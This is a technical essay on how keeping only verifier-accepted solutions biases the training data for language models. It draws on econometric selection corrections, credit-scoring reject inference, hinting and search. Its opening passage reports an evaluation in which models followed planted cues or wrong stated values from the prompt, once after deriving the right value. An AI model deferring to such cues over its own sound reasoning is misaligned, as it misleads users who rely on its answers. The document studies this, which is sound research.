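- When the prompt told deepseek-v4-pro to rely on a stated value that was wrong, it gave that value in all 12 cases. In one it had already derived the right value in its reasoning. A correctness filter would discard all 12, including the good derivation.
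- GLM-5.3 followed a planted cue in 5 of 50 tasks under pressure from the prompt. All five cues happened to be right, so all five attempts would pass.

Whether these attempts passed depended on the cue being right, and the quality of the reasoning made no difference.

All of this evidence is about evaluation, since Pan and Pan trained no model. They measured compliance by the response to a separate, altered task, so it is not a feature of the text that a fine-tuned model would copy. Their result does show that filtering for correctness changes the measured frequency of a trait the filter does not test for. It would take a training experiment to find out whether training passes on such a trait.

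### Where the analogy with wages breaks down

Training data differ from wage data in what a lab can observe.

| | Wage survey | Lending | Training on accepted solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Person | Applicant | Attempt |
| Enters the sample if | The person works | The lender approves the loan | The verifier accepts the attempt |
| Quantity of interest | Wage offer | Repayment | Soundness of the reasoning |
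| Known for selected units? | Yes | Yes, eventually | Only if someone grades it |
| Known for the others? | No | No | Only if someone grades it |

Econometricians distinguish truncated samples, which contain no record of the excluded units, from censored samples, which record their characteristics but not their outcomes. *Fair Regression under Sample Selection Bias* (Du, Wu and Tong, 2021) gives the example of predicting college achievement from SAT scores. Applicants who never went to college have SAT scores but no college results, so the sample is censored. An economist can use a censored sample to estimate how likely each unit was to be selected, but needs another source for that estimate when the sample is truncated.

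A lab that logs its sampling has the full text and verdict for every attempt, including the failures. For *Aryabhata* (2025), a model for Indian engineering entrance exams, the developers sampled four solutions per question and recorded how many were correct. They had 31,470 questions with no correct solution and 9,647 with exactly one, and they set the unsolved questions aside for reinforcement learning. Logged failures can also be used for training. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) has a language model judge each step of a failed attempt. But if the lab publishes only its accepted solutions, everyone who downloads them gets a truncated sample, with no record of the failures.

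A lab that wants to know how its model ordinarily behaves doesn't need a Heckman correction, because it can put the rejected attempts back in the sample. Two things remain unobserved even with complete logs.

The true quality of accepted solutions is not directly observed. A wage survey records the wages of people who work, but a matching final answer is only a proxy for a solution's soundness, so Heckman's outcome equation has no data until someone grades some solutions. If graders look only at accepted ones, the lab has created a selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can see. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the core difficulty, which is that the data for evaluating a decision system come from the system one hopes to improve.

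The other is the set of solutions that the model never sampled, which no adjustment to the logged attempts can recover.

### When reweighting is enough

Suppose a lab has graders' scores for the accepted solutions and wants to estimate how sound the model's attempts are in general. The usual way to correct for this selection is importance weighting, which weights each accepted solution by one over its probability of acceptance. In the example with short solutions, an accepted attempt gets a weight of 1/0.9 on the easy problem and 1/0.1 on the hard one, which returns the weighted share of short solutions to the true 50%.

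Reweighting accepted attempts corrects selection bias when acceptance depends only on recorded features, such as which problem the attempt addressed. Accepted and rejected attempts with the same features are then alike on average, so only the proportions of the feature groups need correcting. Every combination of features must also have some accepted attempts, because a weight can't be applied to an empty group.

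Weighting fails under selection on unobservables, where acceptance depends on hidden factors that also affect the quantity of interest. If the two groups from the earlier example, with acceptance rates of 20% and 80%, are equally large, accepted units exceed their group's true average by 0.84 on average in the first group and 0.21 in the second. Without weights, the second group supplies four fifths of the sample, so the average excess is 0.2 × 0.84 + 0.8 × 0.21 = 0.34. Correct weights restore the groups to equal size but raise the average excess to 0.53, because they give more influence to the first group's accepted units, which are the least typical of their group.

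### Why the correction needs an instrument

Heckman's correction estimates the bias in two steps. The economist first uses everyone in the survey, workers and non-workers, to estimate each person's probability of working, and computes λ from it. The economist then regresses wages on x and λ among workers. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and subtracting the λ term from the fitted equation gives an estimate of the relation between wages and characteristics in the whole population.

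λ is hard to tell apart from x. If the same characteristics drive both working and wages, λ is just a function of those characteristics. Mai and Wu (2023) note in *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* that this function is close to a straight line over a wide range. A regression then can't separate education's effect on wages from its effect on who works. Mai and Wu also cite a simulation in which an ordinary regression on the biased sample did better than Heckman models that had no valid way to separate λ from x.

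An instrument solves this problem. It is a variable that affects the outcome only through its effect on selection. Suppose two groups have the same education, but 20% of one and 80% of the other work, purely because of differences in local childcare. Their true wage offers are equal on average, so any difference between their average observed wages must come from selection. With the earlier numbers, the observed averages differ by 0.84 − 0.21 = 0.63, while λ differs by 1.40 − 0.35 = 1.05, so ρσ = 0.63/1.05 = 0.6. If childcare also affected the wages that employers offer, perhaps because prosperous towns have more of it, this estimate would be wrong, and we couldn't detect the error from the wage data alone.

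*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026) tested the correction on neural networks that predict a number and an interval meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The main experiment generated 2,000 synthetic units and selected about half of them, rarely selecting from one part of the input range. Selection also depended on a hidden factor correlated at 0.9 with the noise in the outcome. The table gives the share of outcomes that fell within their intervals in the rarely selected region, where units had at most a 30% chance of selection.

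| Method | Instrument? | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Yes | 64.4% |
| Reweighting with exact probabilities | Yes | 43.1% |
| Heckman, two-step | Yes | 88.9% |
| No correction | No | 28.8% |
| Heckman, two-step | No | 40.3% |
| Heckman, both equations fitted jointly | No | 84.7% |

All five networks in the ensemble had learned the same biased relation, so they agreed with each other and the uncorrected intervals were too narrow. When Howe set the correlation to zero, the problem disappeared, so scarce data in the avoided region was not the cause.

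Exact reweighting raised the average prediction error in the avoided region from 0.44 without correction to 0.68. A unit that entered the sample despite a low chance of selection probably had an extreme hidden factor, and it received one of the largest weights. The two-step correction reduced the error to 0.002.

Without an instrument, the two-step correction raised coverage from 28.8% to 40.3%, but the intervals were still nearly useless. Coverage can be high even when the correction fails. The joint fit reached 84.7%, but it estimated the hidden correlation at 0.14 when the true value was 0.9, and its predictions were off by 0.58 on average. Coverage was high because predictions varied so much across its networks that the intervals were wide enough to contain most outcomes.

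Howe also imposed this kind of selection on real data about Californian house prices and wine quality. The two-step correction, with an instrument, gave the best-calibrated intervals in the avoided regions among the methods that did not see the full data. On published benchmark results, where researchers choose which scores to report and no instrument is available, 8 of 13 fits returned a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, a standard sign that the data can't identify it. None of these experiments trains a model to generate text, and Howe designed the selection rule in the ones where the correction worked. They show that exact reweighting can fail badly, but not how often hidden selection of this strength occurs in training pipelines.

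### Instruments and audits in a training loop

Howe suggests that machine learning often has natural instruments, such as which annotator or batch produced an example, or deliberate randomness in what a system explores. Training loops offer more candidates because developers control so much of them. The candidates below are untested proposals for language-model training.

A lab could randomly assign each problem a sample budget of 4 or 32 attempts. A problem that the model solves 5% of the time would then have a 19% or an 81% chance of contributing at least one accepted solution. The random assignment changes which problems enter the accepted set but not the problems themselves. If graders found the accepted solutions less sound in the 32-attempt group, that difference would help estimate how unsound solutions would be for problems that have no accepted solution.

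A random budget is a valid instrument only if it doesn't affect the solution that graders see. This condition fails if the lab keeps the shortest accepted solution to each problem, because a larger budget yields shorter solutions. Grading one accepted solution at random would avoid this. Even then, a random budget doesn't correct for selection among attempts at the same problem, because it doesn't change the chance that any one attempt passes.

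**Randomised checks.** For selection among attempts, the lab could run a random subset of the available tests on each program. An easier draw of tests makes the same program more likely to pass without changing its quality. However, some programs would enter the accepted set after a weaker check, unless the lab ran the full suite before training.

Graders could instead audit a random sample of attempts, both accepted and rejected. This requires neither an instrument nor an assumption about normal distributions. If 10% of accepted solutions are unsound, auditing 200 of them would estimate that share to within about four percentage points. Including rejected attempts would also give an estimate of the covariance between soundness and passing, and therefore of the whole shift that the identity describes. These estimates depend on the graders' accuracy and don't cover solutions that the model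 never wrote.

### What lenders learned from approving loans at random

Banks have long faced the selective labels problem because they see repayment only on loans they approve. Reject inference methods use rejected applicants in building a credit-scoring model. In *Specification and Informational Issues in Credit Scoring*, Kiefer and Larson (2004) asked whether models built only on approved loans were less useful than they should be, then examined the value of reject inference.

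*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) shows the size of the problem using data from a lender in Spain that had approved 1,967 applications at random, including many it would normally have refused. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of those approved in the usual way.

In a credit-scoring study by Kozodoi and colleagues, correcting the training data helped only a little. They measured the share of approved loans that would be bad if a scoring model accepted the safest 20% to 40% of applicants. That share was 23.9% when the model ignored rejected applicants, 23.8% with Heckman's two-step method and 23.5% with reweighting. Their own method, which infers outcomes for selected rejected applicants and adds them to the training data, lowered it to 22.1%. The common shortcut of treating every rejected applicant as a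 defaulter gave the worst result, 31.4%.

In their simulations, Heckman's method beat theirs only when a hidden characteristic decided more than 20% of the approvals. It did poorly when the lender's scores were accurate and nothing was hidden, because approval and repayment were too closely correlated. An accurate verifier might cause the same problem, since passing would be almost the same as being correct.

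Selection bias harmed evaluation far more than training. In one simulation, testing on previously approved applicants gave a prediction that 1.4% of newly approved loans would go bad, but the true figure was 21%. The simulation involved no hidden factors. A validation set drawn from accepted solutions has a similar flaw, because it contains only problems that the earlier model solved.

Lenders that don't approve some applicants at random need other evidence. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) used credit reports to see how rejected applicants performed on other loans, which more than 90% of applicants had. The nearest equivalent for a lab would be to run a second, independent verifier on rejected attempts. Where hidden factors matter and no such evidence exists, reject inference depends entirely on expert judgement, and *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) warns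 that nobody can then test whether the model is appropriate.

Random approval avoids that dependence, and lenders can limit its cost. *Microcredit in Theory and Practice Using Randomized Credit Scoring for Impact Evaluation* describes a scheme that sorts applicants into creditworthy, uncreditworthy and marginal, and approves the marginal ones with a preassigned probability. The lender limits the added risk to borderline cases and learns whether its threshold is in the right place, but it learns little about applicants far below that threshold. A lab can study its rejected attempts at lower risk, because a grader can read a rejected solution without adding it to the training data, whereas a lender has to make a loan to find out whether the borrower repays.

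## How hard problems drop out, and what hints and search put in their place

A lab can read its rejected attempts at any time, and on its hardest problems it may have no other attempts. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each of three problems.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Expected accepted solutions | 6.4 | 1.6 | 0.08 |
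| Share of the expected total | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| Chance of no accepted solution | almost 0 | 17% | 92% |

Raising the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 64 lowers the chance that the hard problem contributes nothing from 92% to 53%. But each problem's share of the expected successes stays the same, because every expected count grows eightfold.

Real datasets have the same imbalance. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined MetaMathQA, a public dataset built by sampling solutions to MATH problems from GPT-3.5 and keeping the correct ones. They found no sampled solution for 51.1% of the problems at the hardest of MATH's five levels. That level has the most problems but supplied only 10.5% of the solutions.

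Repeated rounds can make the imbalance worse. In *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) call the gradual disappearance of solutions to hard problems "tail narrowing". Their models gained most in the first round and stopped improving after the third. Scores rose when the researchers added a human-written solution for every problem the model had failed to solve. The lack of solutions to hard problems therefore probably contributed to the plateau, although the human solutions also introduced reasoning that the models had never produced.

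Training on easy problems helps a model somewhat with hard ones. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth. The training puzzles had two or three people, and the researchers used the true solutions to separate right attempts from wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 62.0% to 78.4% on puzzles of that size and from 10.3% to 21.4% on puzzles with six to eight people. When the model judged its own attempts instead, accuracy on the larger puzzles reached only 17.5%. The training compared right attempts with wrong ones, so imitating only the right ones might help less on larger puzzles.

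### What each weighting optimises

The effect of the imbalance depends on how developers weight the accepted solutions. Giving each problem equal weight approximately maximises the average log success rate, whose gradient is ∇p / p for a problem with success rate p. Pooling all accepted solutions weights each problem by how often it supplies one, which is p, so the gradient becomes ∇p, the gradient of the success rate itself. A gain of one percentage point therefore counts the same on every problem under pooling, but under equal weighting it counts 80 times as much on the hard problem as on the easy one.

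This is the same inverse-probability weighting that corrects a biased sample, and it cannot help when the hard problem has no accepted solution, as happens in 92% of batches. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what the equal-weight rule optimises when some problems are missing. With N attempts per problem, the expected gradient is

∇p × [1 − (1 − p)^N] / p

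The bracket is Pass@N, the chance that the problem contributes at all. The factor multiplying ∇p is at most N, so with eight attempts a problem counts at most eight times as much as it would under pooling. In *ANCORA* (2026), which uses the same rule, a single success in eight attempts gets exactly that eightfold weight.

The expression also equals the sum of the gradients of Pass@1 through Pass@N, each divided by its k. The gradient of Pass@k is k(1 − p)^(k−1)∇p, so dividing by k and summing gives a geometric series that equals the formula above. Extra attempts therefore change the training objective as well as reducing noise, because they add terms that reward solving a problem occasionally.

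The table shows how much a one-point gain on each problem counts, relative to the easy one.

| Rule | Easy (0.8) | Medium (0.2) | Hard (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all accepted solutions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, eight attempts | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| GRPO, unlimited attempts | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Equal weight per problem, eight attempts | 1 | 3.3 | 6.2 |
| Equal weight per problem, unlimited attempts | 1 | 4 | 80 |

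GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate on a problem. This is the same at 0.8 as at 0.2, so the easy and medium problems count equally. Likewise, a problem the model solves 99% of the time counts as much as one it solves 1% of the time. Davis and Recht show that GRPO approximately maximises the arcsine of the square root of the success rate, and say they are not sure why that would be a good goal.

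### The link to expectation-maximisation

The equal-weight rule also follows from expectation-maximisation (the "EM" in ReST-EM), a standard way to fit a model when part of the data is hidden. Here we observe that the answer is correct, but the reasoning that led to it is hidden. The expectation step works out which reasoning probably produced the correct answer. Sampling solutions from the model and keeping the correct ones approximates this step. The maximisation step then refits the model to that reasoning through fine-tuning.

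In the textbook version, each problem counts once, so repeating the two steps raises the average log success rate. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which also treats reasoning as hidden, shows that ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning instead multiplies each problem's term in that average by the model's success rate on the problem. The pull towards successful reasoning is then 80 times as strong on the easy problem as on the hard one.

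Researchers disagree about whether log success is a better goal. Tajwar and colleagues call it the principled choice because ordinary supervised learning maximises the log-probability of the correct label. Davis and Recht object that this analogy holds only when a question has a single correct response, whereas a maths problem has many acceptable solutions. They add that training with either goal would make a flexible enough model always right. Real models are far from always right, so the choice between the goals has to be based on experiments.

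### What rebalancing has gained

Tong and colleagues compared ordinary filtering with two alternatives. One kept sampling until each problem had 40 correct solutions, and the other collected more solutions for harder problems, up to 192 per problem. Each of the three methods produced a dataset of about 590,000 examples. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model trained | Ordinary filtering | 40 per problem | More for harder problems |
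|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

The two weaker models gained three to four and a half points, and the two stronger ones gained about one. Tong and colleagues suspect that the stronger models had already learned most of what they could from these problems. One specialised mathematics model wrote all the solutions, so the experiment shows the effect of the mix of problems, not the effect of a model training on its own output.

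If a model did sample for itself, training on a fixed number of correct solutions per problem would follow the exact gradient of log success, as Davis and Recht prove. But collecting forty correct solutions takes about 50 attempts on the easy problem, 200 on the medium one and 4,000 on the hard one. Tong and colleagues drew about 150 million samples, which took 160 days of computing on one GPU, to reach their target number of correct solutions for over 95% of the problems. Collecting only one solution per hard problem would take fewer samples, but adding this to ordinary filtering made little difference to their MATH scores.

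Later studies mostly suggest that the mix of training data matters more than the number of attempts. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) applies the loop to models that read images. Eight attempts per question raised one model's average score by 10.13 points. Further attempts added little, but rebalancing easy and hard questions helped. In *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026), harder problems received 2, then 10, then 100 attempts. Fine-tuning directly on the resulting data brought only marginal gains, and mixing it with data from multi-turn conversations worked better.

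Favoring harder problems does not always help, however. Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *HS-STaR* that very hard problems contributed much less than problems at the edge of the model's ability, and they moved their sampling budget to the latter. When a problem has few accepted solutions, each one is also more likely to have been accepted by mistake, and giving it a large weight magnifies the verifier's error. Some methods nevertheless go further and update only on problems the model has not yet solved.

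The largest reported gains come from reinforcement learning. Tajwar and colleagues changed one line of a standard algorithm so that it divided by each problem's average reward, which gives the equal-weight rule. When they trained a small network on a million mazes, the new rule with 4 attempts per maze beat a plain REINFORCE variant with 128. They also trained two language models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. The new rule matched or beat GRPO on all four test sets. With a perfect verifier to pick out correct answers, its models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO's.

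The new equal-weight rule was slower at first on a small fixed dataset. GRPO and the REINFORCE variant peaked after about 10 passes through the data, and the equal-weight rule overtook them only after about 30. These algorithms draw new samples as the model changes and learn from failures, so the gains may not fully carry over to fine-tuning on a fixed set of accepted solutions.

### Hints that show the answer

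STaR's hints were meant for problems with no accepted solution. The model was shown the correct answer and asked to write reasoning that led to it. If the reasoning reached that answer, it was added to the accepted set without the hint, as though the model had written it unaided.

Ding and colleagues compared this with other ways of finding correct solutions to hard problems. The table shows the share of training problems for which each method found a correct solution, followed by its average test score on the three problem collections used in training.

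| Method | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Eight attempts per problem | 52.6%; 21.5 | 68.6%; 36.9 |
| Up to 128 attempts on hard problems | 80.7%; 23.8 | 88.7%; 37.6 |
| Answer as a hint | 99.0%; 23.4 | 98.5%; 38.7 |
| First steps of a human solution as a hint | 82.0%; 25.9 | 90.2%; 41.6 |

Showing the model the answer produced an accepted solution to nearly every problem, but the student models' scores did not rise to match. Giving it only the first steps of a human solution solved fewer problems but produced better student models, perhaps partly because those steps contain human reasoning. Models shown the whole human solution tended to skip steps in their own version.

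In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of showing the model the answer. They had Qwen3-8B write solutions to the same 935 problems under two prompts, one that gave only the problem and one that also gave the answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. For each prompt, they kept one solution with a correct final answer per problem and fine-tuned a copy of the model on those solutions, using identical settings. For code problems, the answer was a reference program, and a solution counted as correct if it passed the tests.

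| Test | Trained on solutions written without the answer | Trained on solutions written with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| AIME (harder competition problems) | 71.7% | 44.4% |
| MBPP+ (code) | 68.3% | 58.8% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 54.8% | 54.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | 37.6% | 40.2% |

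Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before any of this training, so training on its unaided solutions left that score unchanged, and training on the other solutions lowered it. The drop grew with difficulty, from nothing on the easiest problems to about 20 points on the hardest. On the multiple-choice tests, the differences were within the noise.

Length did not cause the damage, although the solutions written with the answer in view were shorter. When Lee and colleagues cut the unaided solutions to the same lengths, the model trained on them still scored 95.0%.

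The clearest symptom was that the answer appeared too soon, coming in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47.4% of the solutions written with the answer provided and in 26.6% of the others. Lee and colleagues split the solutions written with the answer into those where it appeared early and the rest. In one set of runs, training on the early-answer solutions gave a score of 64.2% on MATH-500, and training on the rest gave 86.2%. The choice of problems did not cause this gap, since training on unaided solutions to the same two sets of problems gave 94.0% and 94.8%. Deleting the line where the answer first appeared, about 1.4% of a typical solution, raised the score from training on the early-answer solutions to 88.8%.

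Most of the harm came from the instruction to argue towards the answer. When the prompt still showed the answer but told the model to derive it first, the trained model scored 90.7%. Two more neutral prompts that also showed the answer gave 93.7% and 94.3%.

### Predicting and explaining the damage

The same symptom predicts the damage before any training. Lee and colleagues measured how much more often a model states the answer early when it is shown the answer. Across eight models from four families, this increase had a correlation of 0.96 with the later loss on MATH-500. With only eight models, the 95% interval on the correlation runs from 0.79 to 0.99. They left out a ninth model because both of its trained versions broke down and scored under 5%. For one model from a family outside the original fit, they predicted a loss of 17.4 points and observed 17.6. For another, they predicted 24.4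 and observed 29.8.

The proposed explanation is that prompts with and without the answer sample from different distributions. Without the answer, the model draws from P(reasoning | problem) and has to try approaches until one works, whereas with the answer it draws from P(reasoning | problem, answer) and can justify a conclusion it already has. The trained model has therefore learned to write reasoning that depends on having the answer, but at test time it sees only the problem.

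Its behaviour fits this account. It had trained on shorter solutions but wrote longer ones than the other student, and it failed to reach a usable answer on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student. It had also learned to state its own answer early. The multiple-choice results fit too, since choosing an option takes little derivation.

Both arms of the main experiment needed a correct solution to every problem, so Lee and colleagues used only problems that the model could solve without help. STaR, by contrast, gives the model hints on the problems it failed. In a separate test that followed STaR's procedure, adding hinted solutions to the failed problems lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 95.2% to 91.2%. The score of a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained fell from 92.2% to 90.7%.

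The model's initial accuracy also matters. This second model scored 79.6% before fine-tuning, 82.4% after training only on solutions written with access to the answer, and 89.7% after training on unaided solutions. A weaker model can therefore improve with hinted data and still do worse than it would have without hints. That improvement may be why earlier studies found hints useful.

Hints can work better with a correction. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate model to read the answer and propose reasoning, using examples that other models had written without seeing the answer. They chose a training objective meant to stop this model from taking shortcuts such as copying the answer into the reasoning. They then scored each proposal by two factors:

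- the probability that the ordinary model would write it without the answer, divided by the probability that the hinted model would write it (averaged per token to reduce noise)
- how often the ordinary model reached a correct answer from it

The first factor lowers the score of reasoning that is likely only when the answer is visible. Zhou and colleagues trained on the best-scoring proposal for each question and a stronger model's original solution. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 55.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.2% when the proposing model was given no hint.

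### Search as a source of rare solutions

Search can find rare solutions without showing the model the answer. Suppose the hard problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 63% of the time. It gets all ten right in about 1% of attempts, so independent sampling needs about 100 attempts, or 1,000 steps. If a program could check each step right after the model took it, the model could retry only the wrong steps and would finish in about 16 steps, including retries.

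A perfect check on each step is rare, so search programs rely on estimates. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations from each position during training. At every position s along the way, it followed the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, P(s,a) is the probability the network gives it, and c is a constant. N(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and N(s,a) is the number that have passed through the move. The second term favours moves to which the network gives a high probability and which the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as the search tries a move more often, so the choice then depends on the average result.

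The training target for each move is its share of the search's visits. If the network gives a winning move 2% and the search, after a few good results, spends 60% of its simulations there, the network learns to give the move 60%. Success conditioning could raise the move from 2% to at most 4% if the old policy won half its games from that position. Search moves the target further because it uses early results to decide where to spend later simulations, whereas independent attempts make no use of each other's results.

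### When the student can absorb the search

A student can learn such a target if the right choice depends on information in its input and it can do the necessary calculation. In chess, the network and the search start from the same position, and the search adds only the rules and the network's own estimates. The network still cannot learn choices that require more calculation than it can do in one pass.

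Suppose a search finds a substitution that works because the equation is symmetric. The symmetry is visible in the problem, so the student can learn a rule that applies to other equations. If the search instead found the substitution by trying twenty with no reason to prefer any of them, the student can learn only that this one fits this problem.

A different kind of gap appears when the search has information that the student will never have. The agent in the earlier example fetches a figure from one of two unreliable web services, where A returns the data in half of calls and B in a quarter. Suppose a lab runs the search in a simulator that can undo a call. The search tries A, and if A fails, it rewinds and tries B. If the services fail independently, the search succeeds 62.5% of the time. The lab keeps only the final path, so every accepted trajectory shows one successful call, to A in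 80% of cases and to B in 20%.

A student that imitates these trajectories perfectly calls A 80% of the time and B 20%, with no information about which service is working. It succeeds in 45% of runs, compared with 40% for the old policy, 62.5% for the search, and 50% for always calling A.

More training data would not close this gap. At best, the student can match the average of the search's choices over everything the student cannot see. Its imitation loss at that choice cannot fall below 0.50 (in natural-log units), even though the search results always showed which call had worked. If the lab kept the failed call in the trajectory, the student could learn to try A, read the error and then try B. That would restore the 62.5% if the real task allows a second call.

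When a search has information the student lacks, its solutions can also leave out steps the student would need to gather information. Suppose a search uses a hidden test suite to choose among possible fixes for a bug. It can find the right fix without running the program or reading a log, so the accepted trajectory goes straight from the bug report to the fix. The student has no hidden tests and would need to inspect the program first, but its training examples skip that step.

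## What is lost when failed attempts are discarded

When the verifier rejects a trajectory, filtering removes every step from the training data, including the correct ones. Keeping only the direct path to each solution also removes the dead ends and the recoveries from them.

### Sound steps in failed attempts

SWE-smith is a public collection of about 25,000 attempts by coding agents to fix software bugs, and 61% of them failed their tests. Slinko and colleagues checked 20 attempts by hand and found that mistakes made up at most 24% of the steps, even in failed attempts. They then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on attempts from the collection and tested it on real bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The model fixed 7.0% of the bugs before training, 30.9% after training on 5,000 successful attempts and 28.5% after training on 5,000 failed ones, so most of the gain from the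 successes was also available from the failures. But adding the whole failed attempts to the successful ones lowered the fix rate from 30.9% to 28.5%.

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on mathematics and short programs. They had a 27-billion-parameter model write 64 solutions to each training problem, then built one training set from solutions with right final answers and another from solutions with wrong ones. The table gives a 2-billion-parameter student's best test accuracy after training on each set. In the game Countdown, the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target.

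| Test | Human solutions | Model solutions, wrong answers | Model solutions, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MATH | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown | none available | 16% | 36% |

Students trained on model-written solutions with wrong answers outscored those trained on correct human solutions on all three tests where both kinds existed. Chandra and colleagues tested two explanations, including Singh and colleagues' guess that models learn more easily from text similar to their own. When the larger model paraphrased the human solutions, the student's MATH score rose from 17% to 20%. A 9-billion-parameter student's score rose from 30% to 37%, higher than with either kind of model-written solution.

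The other explanation is that a solution with a wrong answer is mostly sound. To test this, the researchers had the larger model write solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with right-answer solutions. MATH accuracy fell from 23% with none of these deliberately wrong solutions in the training set to 18% when they made up a quarter of it and 8% when they made up all of it. Training on ordinary wrong-answer solutions gave 19%, about the same as when a quarter were deliberately wrong. The researchers also read ten ordinary wrong-answer solutions and ten right-answer ones, and found that six of the former had only minor faults and four of the latter were fundamentally flawed.

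The comparison with human solutions mainly shows that it matters who wrote the text. The last two columns of the table show the effect of filtering. Training on right answers gave better results on three of the four tests, with the widest gap on Countdown, where a single wrong operation makes the result wrong.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, found a case where filtering for correct answers seemed to hurt. A reasoning model wrote solutions to 1,000 hard problems and got 421 right. The researchers shortened each solution to the part that a related model without extended reasoning needed to reach the answer, then trained the reasoning model on the results. Training on all 1,000 examples gave 50.0% and 53.3% on the competition tests AIME25 and HMMT25, while training on only the 421 correct ones gave 43.3% and 33.3%. Fan and colleagues attribute the drop to the filter mostly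 removing long, exploratory attempts at hard problems, which reduced the standard deviation in length from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300.

The explanation is plausible, but the scores are weak evidence for it. Each test has 30 problems, so the gaps are only two problems and six, apparently from single runs. The larger training set also had more than twice as many examples. In the main results, which average 16 responses per problem, the full method scored only 32.7% on HMMT25 with what appears to be the same model. Training on either set also lowered the AIME25 score from 73.3%.

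The evidence that long attempts are valuable is stronger. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, trained models on about 500,000 solutions that all had correct answers. Removing the longest fifth of these solutions lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks by 2.9 to 6.5 points. A correctness filter that removes long attempts could do similar damage. Giving more weight to hard problems cannot repair that damage if no attempts at those problems passed the filter.

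### Why recovery goes unlearned

Suppose a model solves an equation like this:

1. 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5
2. 3x − 2 = 2x + 5
3. x = 7
4. Check: the left side is 15 and the right side is 19, so line 2 is wrong.
5. 3x − 6 = 2x + 5
6. x = 11
7. Check: both sides are 27.

A lab that keeps only the direct path trains on lines 1, 5, 6 and 7. In such data, every check succeeds and every value of x is correct. A student model trained on it will still sometimes make the mistake in line 2 and reach x = 7, but its training data contained no failed checks. It may then give 7 as the answer, or write a check that falsely shows the two sides as equal, because they were always equal in training.

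The harm grows with the length of the task. If a model makes a mistake in 2% of steps and never recovers, it completes a 50-step task 36% of the time. If it repairs half of its mistakes, it completes the task 61% of the time.

The verifier alone keeps attempts in which the model slips and then recovers. Suppose a model slips in 40% of its attempts, repairs a quarter of those slips, and fails only when a slip goes unrepaired. The verifier then accepts 70% of attempts, and one in seven of these contains a repaired slip. The student sees fewer slips than the model makes, but every slip it sees is corrected, so exact success conditioning would teach it to correct every slip. The recoveries disappear when a lab trims solutions to the direct path or prefers the shortest and cleanest ones, as Yu and colleagues did when they ranked solutions with fewer execution errors first.

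### Search traces and clean solutions

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested what a model gains from training on whole searches. They wrote programs that search for Countdown solutions using 12 strategies, and recorded the searches as text, including wrong turns and backtracking. They trained one 250-million-parameter model from scratch on 500,000 of these recordings, and another on the shortest correct path for each of the same problems. Although only 57% of the recorded searches reached a solution, the model trained on them solved 51.27% of new problems, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on correct paths. After further training for correctness, partly by STaR's method, the search-trained models solved 36% of the problems that the original search programs had failed on.

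This comparison favours the search-trained model, because it can try many paths in one response while the other model gets a single try. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, gave both kinds of model the same amount of computation. The model trained on clean solutions used its share to make many independent attempts, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. It now did better than the search-trained model on Countdown, but worse on hard Sudoku puzzles.

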